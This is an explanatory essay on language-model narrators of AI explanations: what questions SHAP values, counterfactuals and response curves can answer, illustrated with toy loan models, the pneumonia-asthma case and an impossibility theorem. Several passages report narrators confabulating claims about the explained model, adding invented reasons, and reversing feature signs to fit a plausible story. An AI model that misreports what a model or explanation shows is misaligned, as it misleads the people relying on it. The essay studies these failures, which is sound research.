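# Follow-up questions that a model explanation cannot answer

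## What a narrated explanation contains and which questions it settles

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research that tries to make the outputs of predictive models understandable to the people who use them or are affected by them. It usually produces a short account of one prediction, such as a list of the inputs that influenced it or a change to the inputs that would have reversed it. Researchers long presented these accounts as charts, which are the same for every reader and do not allow questions. In *Mediators*, Feldhus, Ravichandran and Möller (2022) argued for a conversational agent between the model and its user that would choose among explanations from several methods, put them into words and respond to follow-up questions. The idea had precedents, such as Cawsey's 1991 EDGE system, which used a record of what its user knew, but language models made it much easier to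 carry out.

Someone told that their income lowered their loan score may ask why income counts so heavily, what score a higher income would have brought, or whether the lender treats people fairly. The explanation often contains no information on any of these questions, but a language model can still produce a fluent reply.

A narrated explanation involves two models. The explained model makes the prediction, such as a loan applicant's score or a photograph's label. The narrator is a language model that puts the output of an explanation method into words and answers questions about it, but takes no part in the prediction. Users can easily confuse the parts of such a system. In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, Zhang, Yang and Li (2023) had 60 people discuss explanations of an image classifier. Participants believed they were talking to a chatbot, but human experts typed the replies. One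 participant asked whether the explanation method was what the model used to classify the picture.

The narrator relies mainly on its prompt, the text that developers place before the user's first question. *Conversational Explanations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the prompt of EMCEE, a narrator that also discusses an image classifier. The prompt instructs EMCEE to help the user understand the explanation. It describes the prediction task, the classifier and the explanation method, and gives one example explanation and up to three sample conversations. It does not include the classifier itself, so EMCEE can reword the explanation but cannot run a new photograph through the classifier to see which label comes out.

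A loan adviser built the same way would have in its prompt the applicant's income and debt, the score, the pass mark, the explanation and a paragraph on how to read it. Some newer systems also let the narrator run functions on the explained model. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) tests one such system on credit decisions. Without these functions, the narrator has only the explanation and its general knowledge from training.

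### One loan decision explained in three ways

A hypothetical lender uses a model, model A, that adds points for income to points for debt and approves applicants who score at least 50. An income of 20 thousand adds nothing, 40 thousand adds 10 points, 60 thousand adds 30 and 80 thousand adds 40. Low debt adds 30 points and high debt adds 10. Four incomes and two debt levels make eight possible applicants, so the whole model fits into a table of eight scores.

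| | Income 20 | Income 40 | Income 60 | Income 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low debt | 30 | 40 | 60 | 70 |
| High debt | 10 | 20 | 40 | 50 |

People want explanations of real models because those models have far more entries than anyone could print. In this example, readers can check every claim about the model against the table.

The applicant earns 40 thousand and has high debt. The score is 20, and the lender refuses the loan.

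A feature attribution explains this score by giving each input feature a number, its share of the difference between the prediction and a baseline. The baseline is the average prediction over a set of comparison cases, called the background data. Here the eight kinds of applicant are equally common in the background data, so the baseline is the average of their scores, 40. The applicant's score is 20 points below the baseline, and the attribution has to divide those 20 points between income and debt.

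SHAP values are an attribution that does the sharing with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the winnings of a team among its members. The method starts from the baseline, fills in the applicant's actual values one at a time, lets the remaining features vary as they do in the background data, and records how far the average score moves at each step. With the income of 40 thousand filled in, the average over the two debt levels is 30, a move of −10. Filling in high debt then brings the score to 20, another −10. Since the order might matter, the method also goes the other way round: high debt first takes the average to 30, and the income then takes it to 20. The SHAP value of a feature is its average move over all the orders. For income, writing v for the average score with the named features filled in:

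SHAP(income) = ½ × [v(income) − v(nothing)] + ½ × [v(income, debt) − v(debt)] = ½ × (30 − 40) + ½ × (20 − 30) = −10

The same arithmetic gives debt a value of −10, and the two values add up to the −20 to be explained. The order makes no difference in model A because the score is a plain sum. In a model where a good income raises the score more for people with little debt, the two orders would give different changes, and the SHAP value would be their average.

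The narrator turns this into something like "Your score was 20, against an average of 40. Your income took off 10 points and your debt took off another 10." This narration is accurate and covers nearly everything the explanation contains.

A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the input that would lead to a different prediction. This applicant needs a score of 50 for approval. Having low debt instead of high would raise the score to only 40, as would an income of 60 thousand. An income of 80 thousand would give 50, so it is the smallest change to a single feature that wins approval. Changing both features, to an income of 60 thousand and low debt, would also succeed, with a score of 60. Whether that pair of changes is smaller than doubling the income depends on which measure of distance someone chooses, and a real counterfactual method also needs assumptions about which features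 a person can change. The final explanation ("with 80 thousand you would have had the loan") leaves out these choices.

The response curve, which statisticians call individual conditional expectation (ICE), is the model's output for one case as one feature varies and the others stay fixed. With debt held at high, the applicant's income curve has values of 10, 20, 40 and 50 points at the four incomes. The debt curve has two values, 20 points for high debt and 40 for low. The income curve shows how a raise would change the model's output.

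Together, the two curves pass through five of the eight entries in the table, and the other three could be anything. If the entry for an income of 60 thousand with low debt were 20 instead of 60, both curves would stay the same. But an applicant who raised their income to 60 thousand and cleared their debt would then be refused, and the SHAP values would change from −10 to −7.5 each because the average score would fall to 35.

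### Which questions an explanation settles

The scope of an explanation is the set of questions it settles. A question is out of scope if two models can share the same explanation and still give different answers to the question.

The SHAP explanation supplies three independent numbers, the baseline of 40 and the two contributions of −10. The score of 20 follows from them by addition. Model A has eight entries, and three equations do not determine eight unknowns. A family of scoring tables, with five numbers free to vary, would have produced exactly the explanation that the applicant received. These tables can give different scores for an income of 60 thousand, and it is easy to write down a second loan model that matches A on the SHAP values but differs at that income. So the question "what if I earned 60 thousand?" is out of scope for the SHAP values, although the income curve answers it.

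Whether a question is in scope therefore depends on the question, the explanation, and what else the prompt contains. Suppose the developers add one true sentence saying that the score is the sum of an income part and a debt part. The debt part for high debt is 10 points below average, and the two debt levels are equally common, so the debt part for low debt must be 10 points above average. Switching to low debt would then add 20 points, an answer that the SHAP values alone did not determine. The question about an income of 60 thousand still cannot be answered, because the difference is split among three other incomes in unknown proportions.

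Xuan and colleagues gave a similar account of a realistic case. They trained a small neural network on six features from a public dataset on home-equity credit, presented its output as a score for a higher credit-card limit, and asked nine lay participants four questions about each type of explanation in turn. The following table shows which questions the researchers judged each explanation able to settle, with the answer for the loan applicant in the last column.

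| Question | SHAP values | Counterfactual | Response curves | Answer in model A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which features had the biggest impact on this score? | Yes | No | No | Income and debt tie |
| Did the current value push the score up or down? | Yes | No | No | Down, for both |
| Would a higher value raise or lower the score? | No | No | Yes | Higher income raises it |
| What change would bring the score to 50? | No | Yes | Yes | An income of 80 thousand |

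Some of these verdicts are counterintuitive. A counterfactual that names only income does not show that income mattered most, since income and debt contributed equally in model A. A response curve has no baseline, so the reader cannot tell from it whether the present value helped or hurt. Response curves do settle what to change when only one feature changes, as in the questions Xuan and colleagues asked in their later online study. For joint changes, the reader has to add up the separate curves, which gives the right result for model A but the wrong one for the altered table in which 60 thousand and low debt score only 20.

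A narrator (or its designer) needs to know both that a question is out of scope and what it would take to answer it. Some open questions can be answered in a second, while others can't be answered by any amount of computing. It helps to sort questions into four grades on this basis.

The lowest grade holds questions that can be answered from the explanation alone. For example, if an applicant asks how many points their income took off their score, compared with the average applicant, the narrator only has to read the answer, ten, from the explanation.

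The next group of questions can be settled by running the explained model again. Finding the score at 60 thousand takes a single evaluation, which gives 40. Finding the contributions for the applicant's sister, who earns 60 thousand and has low debt, takes a new SHAP computation with the background data, which gives +10 and +10. Most of the follow-up questions that Feldhus and colleagues anticipated belong to this group. They listed edits to the input (what if this word were missing?), questions about one part of the input, questions about an outcome other than the predicted one, and requests for the same explanation by another method. The exception is their question about which training example most influenced a prediction, which can be answered only if somebody kept the training examples.

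That question belongs to the grade above, where the answer requires further data. Finding out whether the lender refuses more women than men takes a record of each applicant's sex, because Model A has no entry for sex and running it on every applicant in the country would not supply one. Finding out whether the people it turns away repay their debts takes data on repayment. The table of scores also doesn't explain why the step from 40 to 60 thousand is worth 20 points when the steps on either side are worth 10. The most likely place to find the reason is the records from which the lender built the model.

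The last grade is for questions whose answers depend on a value judgement, such as whether it is fair to give debt this much weight or whether a pass mark of 50 is too strict. Answering them well requires data, but two people with all the records may still disagree because one minds wrongful refusals more and the other minds bad loans more. Everyday questions often combine grades. For example, answering "Is the score accurate enough to rely on?" requires data on outcomes and then a decision about what counts as enough.

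### Misreported numbers and misleading attributions

A narrator can mislead people in other ways, and the remedies differ. The simplest case is when it misreports a number. For example, the prompt contains −10 for debt, but the narrator tells the applicant that debt lowered their score by 20 points. Because the right figure is in the prompt, anyone can catch the error by comparing the reply with the prompt, without using the explained model.

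A narrator can also accurately report an explanation that is wrong about the model. Some attribution methods fit a simple stand-in model to the explained model's behaviour near one case and report the stand-in's weights. If the fit is poor, the list may attribute nearly all of the shortfall to debt, even though income contributed just as much in model A. This error can be found only by comparing the narration with the explained model, because the narration matches the prompt. Both teams led by Tong Zhang acknowledge that attribution methods are not always faithful to the underlying model, and for their experiments they picked images on which the more accurate classifiers also had the more sensible explanations. A participant in the 2023 study noticed this problem unaided and asked how anyone could be sure that the explanation method and the classifier followed the same logic.

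An invented answer is a statement about the explained model that comes from neither the explanation nor any computation. Researchers call this confabulation. For example, the narrator tells the applicant that an income of 60 thousand would have won the loan, which is false for model A because the score would have been 40. If the narrator had said instead that a higher income would raise the score, the answer would be true of model A but still invented, because nothing in the prompt supports it and a different model with the same SHAP values could make it false. A correct invented answer also doesn't warn the user that the next one may be wrong.

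This makes invented claims hard to catch with tools that test for truth in general. To clean EMCEE's training conversations, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a detector from 1,500 sentences about machine learning and explanation methods, half of them true and half false. It classified 79.5% of held-out sentences correctly. A typical false sentence was that LIME, a stand-in method, can explain only models specially designed to work with it. Such a detector can learn that the claim about LIME is wrong, but it has no information for checking a claim about one applicant's income. The researchers distinguish factual errors, which the detector targets, from replies that stray from the instructions and the context, which they left for later work. They treat the second problem as a matter of faithfulness, a word Feldhus and colleagues use for how accurately an explanation reflects the model's inner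 workings.

### What people ask

Much of what is known about the questions people ask of AI systems goes back to the XAI Question Bank, which Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) presented in *Questioning the AI*. They listed the explanation methods that existed at the time, worked out which question each could answer, and added questions about training data, output and performance. This gave nine categories: training data, output, performance, How (the model's overall logic), Why (the reason for this prediction), Why not (the reason it wasn't a different one), What if, How to be that (which changes would give a different prediction) and How to still be this (which changes would leave the prediction as it is). They then took the categories to 20 designers and user researchers at IBM, each of whom described what the users of one of the company's AI products wanted to know.

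Of the 170 user questions collected in the interviews, 124 (73%) fell under the question bank's nine categories. This percentage measures how many questions the bank covers, not how many a given explanation answers. A narrator with only the loan applicant's SHAP values in its prompt can answer only Why questions, and only by stating how many points each feature took off. Why not, What if and the two How-to-be categories need further runs of the model, as does an account of its overall logic. Questions about training data and performance need records and outcomes.

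The designers ranked Why and Why not questions near the top of their users' concerns and reported them for every product. They repeatedly ranked performance figures at the bottom. They recalled only three questions about other inputs, perhaps because, as Liao and colleagues point out, few commercial products then offered what-if explanations and people seldom ask for what they have never seen. One designer, who worked with sales predictions for clothing, saw an attribution that gave a garment's boot cut as the reason for its poor prospects. She wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have done better, which the attribution did not show.

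These reports about users came from designers at one company. For *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) studied users directly. Twelve art historians thought aloud while they searched museum collections with an image-retrieval system, and the researchers matched their remarks to the bank, which by then had 49 questions. They had to add 11 more. Some concern the interface (what does this button do?). Others are about which museum a picture comes from, whether the system learns from the person using it, and who is responsible for it. A feature attribution doesn't help answer any of these, and running the model again usually doesn't either. Answering them requires documentation. The researchers also had trouble telling some of the original questions apart, which is a reason not to draw fine distinctions between the categories.

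The two studies of conversations about explanations supply counts. In the 60 conversations of 2023, which averaged 27 turns, Zhang and colleagues collected 397 questions:

- 95 on basic concepts of explanation methods
- 91 on how those methods work
- 85 on basic concepts of machine learning
- 68 on the uses, accuracy and limits of machine-learning models
- 42 asking for other explanations or explanations of other predictions
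- 16 on how to read the diagram

The small last number shows that people could mostly read the explanation they were shown, although several thought the heat map measured actual heat and wondered how a photograph could record it. In the 2025 study, 40 conversations with two narrators produced 358 questions: 168 about the explanation shown and its method, 87 about general concepts, and 103 that went further, to new cases, other methods or comparisons.

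Neither study sorted its questions by scope, and the categories do not map neatly onto the four grades. "What is a deep learning model?" has the same answer whichever model made the prediction, so it is not out of scope in the sense defined above. The explanation does not contain the answer, but the narrator can reply from general knowledge without inventing anything about the explained model. In the 2023 study, the two groups of questions about basic concepts made up 180 of the 397, or 45%. The 103 further-reaching questions in the 2025 study are also mixed. One person asked how the classifier would label an animal with its distinctive parts hidden, which requires running the classifier again. Another asked about the limitations of SHAP in practice, which requires general knowledge of the method.

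The setting probably matters as much as how the questions were sorted. Both studies recruited largely through a university in Singapore and asked participants to pick the most accurate of three image classifiers. When Xuan and colleagues ran a trial about a credit decision with 316 people, a language model coded 77.5% of the queries as out of scope.

Across these settings, people ask why a system uses certain features or data, a question that fits none of the nine original categories. Liao and colleagues found it among the 46 questions that the bank did not cover, and no explanation method on their list addressed it. Participants in the 2023 conversations similarly asked how the model knows which features to extract and why the explanation had not highlighted the whole leopard.

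## Why a feature mattered

An applicant who learns that their income took 10 points off their score will probably ask why. They could be asking about the model (which part of the calculation produced the −10?), the training data (which pattern in the lender's records led to that calculation?) or the world (why do people who earn 40 thousand repay less often?). Few people say which one they mean, and a reply such as "people on lower incomes have less left over for repayments" can pass as an answer to all three, but the SHAP value of −10 is not enough to answer any of them.

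In model A, an income of 40 thousand adds 10 points and the average over the four incomes is 20, so the SHAP value is −10. Suppose another lender scores debt the same way, but adds 30 points for an income of 20 thousand, 10 for 40, and 20 for both 60 and 80. The average is still 20 and the SHAP value still −10, although people who earn less than the applicant now get more points. "Your income was too low" is therefore a fair explanation for model A but a false one for the second model. To tell the two cases apart, somebody has to examine the function itself, either by reading the income points off the table if the model is small, or by running the model on many combinations of income and debt if it is larger.

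The function doesn't show what in the data produced it. Applicants on 40 thousand in the lender's records may have repaid less often than richer ones, or the records may hold only a few dozen such people, most of them from one branch in a bad year. Model A would look the same either way. Someone with the records can count the cases behind the low score, check how many of those people repaid, and train the model again on a different sample to see whether the pattern remains.

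The answer to the question about the world doesn't depend on the lender's model. Rent may leave people on 40 thousand with little to spare, jobs at that wage may end more often, or income may have no effect of its own and only be correlated with something else, such as age. Records of who repaid can't easily separate these possibilities. That takes evidence on what happens when income changes and little else does, such as a randomised trial or a pay rise that reached some people and missed others for reasons unrelated to their finances.

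### How much of the number comes from the method

The −10 is partly a result of the explanation method. The calculation so far compared the applicant with background data made up of eight equally common kinds of applicant. A lender could just as reasonably compare the applicant with only the three kinds it approves, because rejected applicants want to know how they differ from successful ones. It could also compare the applicant with people on similar incomes. The model and the applicant are the same in every row of this table.

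| Background data | Baseline | SHAP value of income | SHAP value of debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight kinds of applicant | 40 | −10 | −10 |
| The three kinds that model A approves | 60 | −26.7 | −13.3 |
| The four kinds that earn 20 or 40 thousand | 25 | +5 | −10 |

Income and debt count equally in the first row. Compared with approved applicants, income counts twice as much as debt, and compared with people on similar incomes, it counts in the applicant's favour. All of these values are correct, so nobody can answer "why did income count against me?" without specifying the comparison group.

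A narrator's prompt can also mix two comparison groups. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) gave their narrators each applicant's SHAP values and the average of each feature among accepted applicants. If the SHAP values use a different group as background data, the two comparisons can conflict. In model A, an applicant who earns 60 thousand has a SHAP value of +10 for income when the background data are all eight kinds of applicant, but earns less than the average approved applicant, at about 73 thousand. A narrator could truthfully tell this person both that their income helped them and that it was below the average for approved applicants.

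Correlated features cause a further difficulty. When the method fills in the applicant's income, it has to let debt vary. It can draw debt levels from all the background data or only from people with the applicant's income. Both ways give the same result if income and debt are unrelated, as in the calculation so far.

Now suppose that everyone earning 20 or 40 thousand has high debt, everyone earning 60 or 80 thousand has low debt, and all four incomes are equally common. The lender's model doesn't use income, and gives 20 points for high debt and 60 for low. The baseline is 40 and the applicant scores 20, as before. If the method draws debt levels from everyone, income gets 0 and debt gets −20. If it draws them only from people with the applicant's income of 40 thousand, filling in income first lowers the average from 40 to 20, because everyone on that income has high debt, and filling in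 debt then changes nothing. If debt is filled in first, it lowers the average to 20 and income changes nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each feature gets −10.

The applicant received that explanation even though the model doesn't use income. Statisticians defend both versions. Drawing from everyone credits only the features the model uses, but it involves scoring people who don't exist in the data, such as someone on 40 thousand with low debt. Drawing from similar people measures how much the applicant's income reveals about the score, including what it reveals through debt. If a narrator's prompt lists the SHAP values without naming the version, it doesn't contain enough information to determine whether the model used income at all.

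### The model that learned that asthma protects

The best-known case in which the three readings differ is medical. In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested ways to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that one method, which produced readable rules, learned that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than the general population. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. Without hospital care, their risk is much higher than other people's, so a system that sent home the patients it predicted to be low-risk could have killed some of them.

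The project's neural networks were its most accurate models, but the researchers kept them out of the planned clinical trial. They knew how to fix the asthma problem but didn't know what similar patterns the networks had learned. They worried, for example, that pregnant women might also get aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk.

About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained a model on 9,847 of these patients and tested it on another 4,352. The model adds up one graph for each feature and a few for pairs of features, so a reader can inspect every part of it. The asthma pattern appeared again, this time as a visible term that lowered the risk score, and the researchers could delete or redraw it. That term fully answers the question about the model but not the question about the training data, because none of the 46 features records whether a patient went to intensive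 care. Answering the second question required knowing how hospitals treat people with asthma, which no explanation method run on this model could have revealed. The term also gives the wrong answer to the question about the world, since asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

Suppose a narrator's prompt includes a SHAP value showing that asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk, and the patient asks why. The narrator could easily give a physiological reason, such as that the steroids in an inhaler calm inflamed lungs. This answer would read well, but a patient who believed it might wait longer before seeing a doctor.

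Other features in the same data mattered for reasons that medical knowledge would not suggest. Hospitals recorded a heart rate of 0 for 91% of the patients, either because nobody had measured it or because staff assumed it was normal. No recorded rates fall between 40 and 120. A patient who asks why their heart rate affected their predicted risk may need an explanation of how hospitals recorded it.

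Whether the asthma term is an error depends on what the model is for. In slides for a talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) called the original pneumonia model good for health insurers but in need of repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die given the care they usually receive, and with that care, patients with asthma do have a lower risk of dying.

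### Narrators that add reasons on purpose

Some systems add a reason by design. Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 a table of SHAP values and asked it for a plausible, fluent story about why the model could have made its prediction. One story, about a pupil whom the model expected to fail mathematics, mentions the pupil's poor health and adds that this could be affecting their ability to focus on schoolwork. GPT-4 took the health rating from the table and added the remark about focus itself.

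In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) explicitly told the narrator to report the order and sign of the four most important features and to suggest briefly why each could have contributed as it did. They call these suggestions assumptions. For a model that predicts whether a football team will have the man of the match, a narrative might report that many fouls lowered the team's chances because football does not generally reward aggressive play. The fouls and their sign come from the SHAP table, while the claim about aggressive play is the assumption.

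To score a narrative, a second language model extracts four items for each feature: its rank, its sign, its value and the assumption. The first three have a right answer in the SHAP table. The assumption doesn't, so the researchers tried perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a language model finds a piece of text. If the model gives the successive words (strictly, tokens) of a sentence the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

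perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A predictable sentence has low perplexity. With the small model Llama-3 8B, "Exercise is unhealthy" has almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy". In a first test, the researchers rewrote 47 assumptions from real narratives to make them unreasonable, and perplexity rose for all but five.

The measure failed on the harder test. The researchers reversed both the signs and the order of importance in the SHAP tables, so that narrators had to explain, for instance, why scoring five goals hurt a team's chances. Perplexity should have risen, but it fell in every run for two of the four narrators and rose or fell for the other two. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues suspect that the narrators found a sensible-sounding reason for whatever they had to explain. The narrators also changed back between 15% and 31% of the reversed signs, depending on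 the model, while ordinary slips would account for about 4%. In the data on pupils, they did this most often for past class failures, which are hard to present as an advantage.

Even if it had worked, perplexity would have measured how ordinary a statement about the world sounds, which has no connection to the explained model or its training data. A reason why asthma protects the lungs could score well if it sounded like a health leaflet, and the true reason, that the hospital sent these patients to intensive care, would not necessarily score better.

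Later systems mostly do not score the reasons a narrative adds. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, rejected perplexity as a measure of plausibility and built a loop in which one component checks the narrative against the SHAP table and the narrator corrects the errors found. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as narrator, the simplest version of the loop reduced the number of unfaithful narratives by 90% in three rounds. The check covers only rank, sign and value. When these match, the component reports that the narrative is "100% faithful to the SHAP table", whatever reasons the narrative adds.

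*Explingo*, a system by Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024), similarly grades accuracy against the SHAP explanation. One sample narrative in its data reports that a pupil is less likely to pass and adds that "male students tend to be more likely to fail". A SHAP value for one pupil doesn't establish that claim about the training data.

Sometimes the reason a narrator gives for a feature's effect leads it to misreport that effect. Van den Bulck and colleagues asked five language models to narrate unfavourable decisions about credit, promotion, schooling and law school admission. The models' most frequent error was what the researchers call a plausible falsehood, a statement that sounds reasonable but contradicts the SHAP values. In a dataset on employees, one to five years of experience counted in the employee's favour in every case, but GPT-4o mini presented it as a drawback in 37 of 39 narratives,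 reasoning that longer experience goes with stability and commitment. The two smallest models turned between 51% and 59% of favourable features into reasons for the refusal, compared with 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Comparing a narrative with the SHAP table catches these errors because the sign is wrong, but it can't catch a false reason attached to the right sign.

### Whether a plausible reason helps the reader

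The argument for adding reasons is that most people can do little with a list of signed numbers. When Martens and colleagues asked 68 lay people to pick the sentence that best summarised a credit decision, 84% chose correctly after reading a GPT-4 story and 34% after seeing a SHAP chart. In *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, Cedro and Martens (2026) draw on the philosophy of science to argue that a description reports what the model predicted, whereas an explanation must say why by identifying causes and their effects. A more practical argument is that models learn from records of real events, so many of the patterns they use do have the familiar cause that a narrator would name.

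Five of the 36 data scientists surveyed by Martens and colleagues objected that the reader takes the added reason for a fact about the model, and one wrote that the story was "postulating beyond the facts". The researchers accepted that the stories involve assumptions, as they would if a person had written them. Cedro and Martens rely on the philosopher Wesley Salmon, who held that a story explains an event only if it contains things causally relevant to that event. That condition can be used against the added reasons, because the event here is a prediction. Poor health may well cause a pupil to lose focus, but lost focus did not cause the model's output unless the model learned that effect from the training data, and neither the narrator nor the reader can check whether it did.

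The survey results are also weaker support than they look. People who read the stories did better (65% against 49%) on a question about how the decision would change if two features rose or fell, but SHAP values don't determine the answer to that question. Some of them may have relied on the general knowledge in the story, which gives the right answer as long as the model's behavior matches that knowledge. None of the questions asked people to distinguish what came from the SHAP values from what GPT-4 had added.

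In another of the surveys, 82 people wrote their own account of why a classifier had mislabelled a photograph and then compared it with one from GPT-4. When GPT-4 had a counterfactual explanation to work from, people rated its account at least as convincing as their own in 75% of responses, compared with 67% when it had no explanation. So most of what made GPT-4's accounts convincing didn't depend on evidence about the classifier.

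The objection seems to me decisive against reasons that the narrator presents as part of the explanation, because a reader most needs to be told when the model and common sense disagree. It is weaker against reasons whose source the reader can see.

Feustel, Rach and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, worked with a dialogue system of that kind, which answers questions about loan approvals and diabetes risk. Besides SHAP values, counterfactuals and similar cases, it has a separate type of explanation for domain knowledge, made up of written arguments from outside the model that support or question a decision, for example one about glucose testing. The researchers had a language model reword the system's fixed replies and asked nine experts and eleven lay people to rate both versions. They told raters to mark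 any content from outside the supplied context as incorrect, however plausible, so the kind of reason that Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues requested would have counted as an error.

The experts rated the factual correctness of the original domain knowledge 4.5 out of five and the reworded version 4.6. For SHAP values the score fell from 4.55 to 2.35. Feustel and colleagues trace this drop to a chart with a flipped axis that the language model misread, and did not attribute it to added reasons. The result fits the expectation that a language model can repeat a written argument more reliably than it can interpret a chart, but the ratings are few and the experts hardly agreed on factual correctness. The study did not test whether readers notice that an argument about glucose comes from a different source than the SHAP values.

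A separate source would have helped with the pneumonia model. According to medical texts, asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, while the SHAP value would show that asthma lowered the predicted risk. A narrator would expose this conflict by reporting both, but would have to hide it to tell one coherent story.

Caruana and colleagues offer guesses about why some features mattered. Their model also lowered the risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. They suspect the reason is earlier and more aggressive care, as with asthma, and say they would remove or edit the terms if further investigation confirmed it. They suggest that a small jump in risk at age 67 may be due to retirement, which may change people's activity, insurance and willingness to see a doctor. They say another jump at 86 could arise because doctors treat the very old differently, or could be an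 artefact of the model, and they propose training on another sample to see whether it persists.

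## What would happen with other inputs

An applicant who learns that income took 10 points off their score may well ask how a higher income would have changed it. A guess could be far wrong. For example, a second model, B, scores debt the same way as model A but adds 25 points for an income of 20 thousand, 10 for 40 thousand, 5 for 60 thousand and 40 for 80 thousand.

| | Income 20 | Income 40 | Income 60 | Income 80 |
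|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model B, low debt | 55 | 40 | 35 | 70 |
| Model B, high debt | 35 | 20 | 15 | 50 |
| Model A, high debt | 10 | 20 | 40 | 50 |

The applicant earns 40 thousand and has high debt, so model B gives them 10 + 10 = 20 points, the same as model A. Model B's income points also average 20, so the baseline is still 40 and both SHAP values are still −10. The smallest single-feature counterfactual is still an income of 80 thousand, which brings the score to 50. Switching to low debt would bring it only to 40, and the other two incomes would give scores of 35 and 15. The narrator's prompt would contain the same score, SHAP values and counterfactual whichever model the lender used.

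If the applicant's income rises to 60 thousand, their score rises from 20 to 40 under model A but falls from 20 to 15 under model B. If they also pay off their debt, they score 60 under model A, which is enough for the loan, and 35 under model B. So "a higher income would help" is true for the lender using model A but, for this raise, false for the lender using model B.

A model can easily have a dip like the one at 60 thousand if it was fitted to records with few people on that income. The pneumonia model similarly had unexpected jumps in risk at certain ages.

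### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that pairs like A and B exist very generally. Their theorem covers attribution methods with two properties. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. With φ_j for the attribution of feature j, f for the model, x for the case and X for a case drawn from the background data:

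φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_p = f(x) − E[f(X)]

A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would have if its own function were the whole model. These functions don't have to be straight lines. SHAP has both properties, at least in the common version that draws values for the missing features from all the background data. Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a path from a baseline case to the case in question, also has both.

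The theorem also requires the feature to take a continuous range of values around the case, and some background data to lie outside the stretch of values that the question concerns. The class of possible models must be rich enough to contain, for any behaviour on that stretch, a model that behaves that way there and is made of straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition. The loan models use too few income values for the theorem as stated, but Bilodeau and colleagues note that the same proof would work for discrete features with more than a few values.

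Suppose someone sees only the attribution and has to choose between two behaviours: g₀, where the score rises with income near the applicant's value, and g₁, where it falls. Their specificity is the probability that they choose g₀ when the model does behave like g₀. Their sensitivity is the probability that they choose g₁ when it behaves like g₁. Both probabilities are worst cases, taken for the model on which the person does least well. Whatever rule the person uses to read the attribution,

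specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5, while always answering "it rises" gives a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of 0. Both rules ignore the explanation, and both reach the limit. "No better than random guessing" means that no way of reading the attribution is guaranteed to beat them.

The proof builds two models that a reader of the attribution cannot tell apart. By completeness, the attribution for income is the value of the model's income function at the applicant's income minus the function's average over the background data. The first model's function behaves as g₀ near the applicant's income, and the proof adjusts it elsewhere until its average gives any chosen attribution φ. The second model's function behaves as g₁ near that income, and the proof adjusts it elsewhere to give the same φ. A person who sees φ answers "g₁" with the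 same probability p for both models, so they are right about the first with probability 1 − p and about the second with probability p. Specificity and sensitivity are worst-case probabilities, so they can't exceed these values and add up to at most 1. Model B comes from model A by a similar change. It has 25 points fewer at 60 thousand and 25 more at 20 thousand, which leaves the average unchanged.

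The theorem concerns the worst case over a class of models, and lenders do not choose models to defeat explanations, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average cases. For a very simple family of one-feature curves with a randomly drawn coefficient, the sign of the attribution gave the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval. For 20 test cases per dataset, they used the attribution to guess whether raising a feature by up to a tenth of its range would give a higher output than lowering it, then ran the network to check. Guesses based on SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random in almost all the experiments.

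Simpler methods that measure only the model's slope around the case sometimes did much better on the tabular datasets, though not on images. The slope reliably predicts the effect of a small enough change, but it is a poor guide to the effect of a larger one, such as a 50% increase in income.

### Knowing what kind of model it is

The theorem requires a rich class of models, so a narrator that knows more about the model may be able to say more. The simplest such knowledge is that the score is linear in income. The SHAP value is then the slope times the distance between the applicant's income and the average income in the background data, which is 50 thousand. The slope follows:

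−10 / (40 − 50) = 1 point per thousand

By this calculation, a raise to 60 thousand would add 20 points and bring the score to 40. That is correct for model A but 25 points too high for model B. Model A isn't linear either, so the correct answer there is partly luck. At an income of 80 thousand, the same rule predicts 60 points, but both models give 50. A narrator given the model's score at the new income could have detected the mismatch. The calculation also requires the average income, which a list of SHAP values does not include.

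Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) define when an explanation is informative in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They start from the set of models that could have produced the prediction, then keep only those that would also have produced the explanation. The explanation is informative if the smaller set is less complex than the first, so ruling out a few models is not enough. Complexity here measures roughly how well the functions in a set can fit random noise.

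By this standard, SHAP values are uninformative about decision trees in general but informative about shallow ones. Counterfactuals are uninformative about differentiable functions in general, since these can bend arbitrarily sharply, but informative if there is a limit on how fast the output can change.

A limit of this kind would help the loan applicant. Suppose the lender guarantees that the score never changes by more than one point per thousand of income. The applicant scores 20 at 40 thousand and the counterfactual scores 50 at 80 thousand, so the score at 60 thousand must be between 30 and 40. Only model A satisfies the guarantee, because model B's score rises by 35 points between 60 and 80 thousand.

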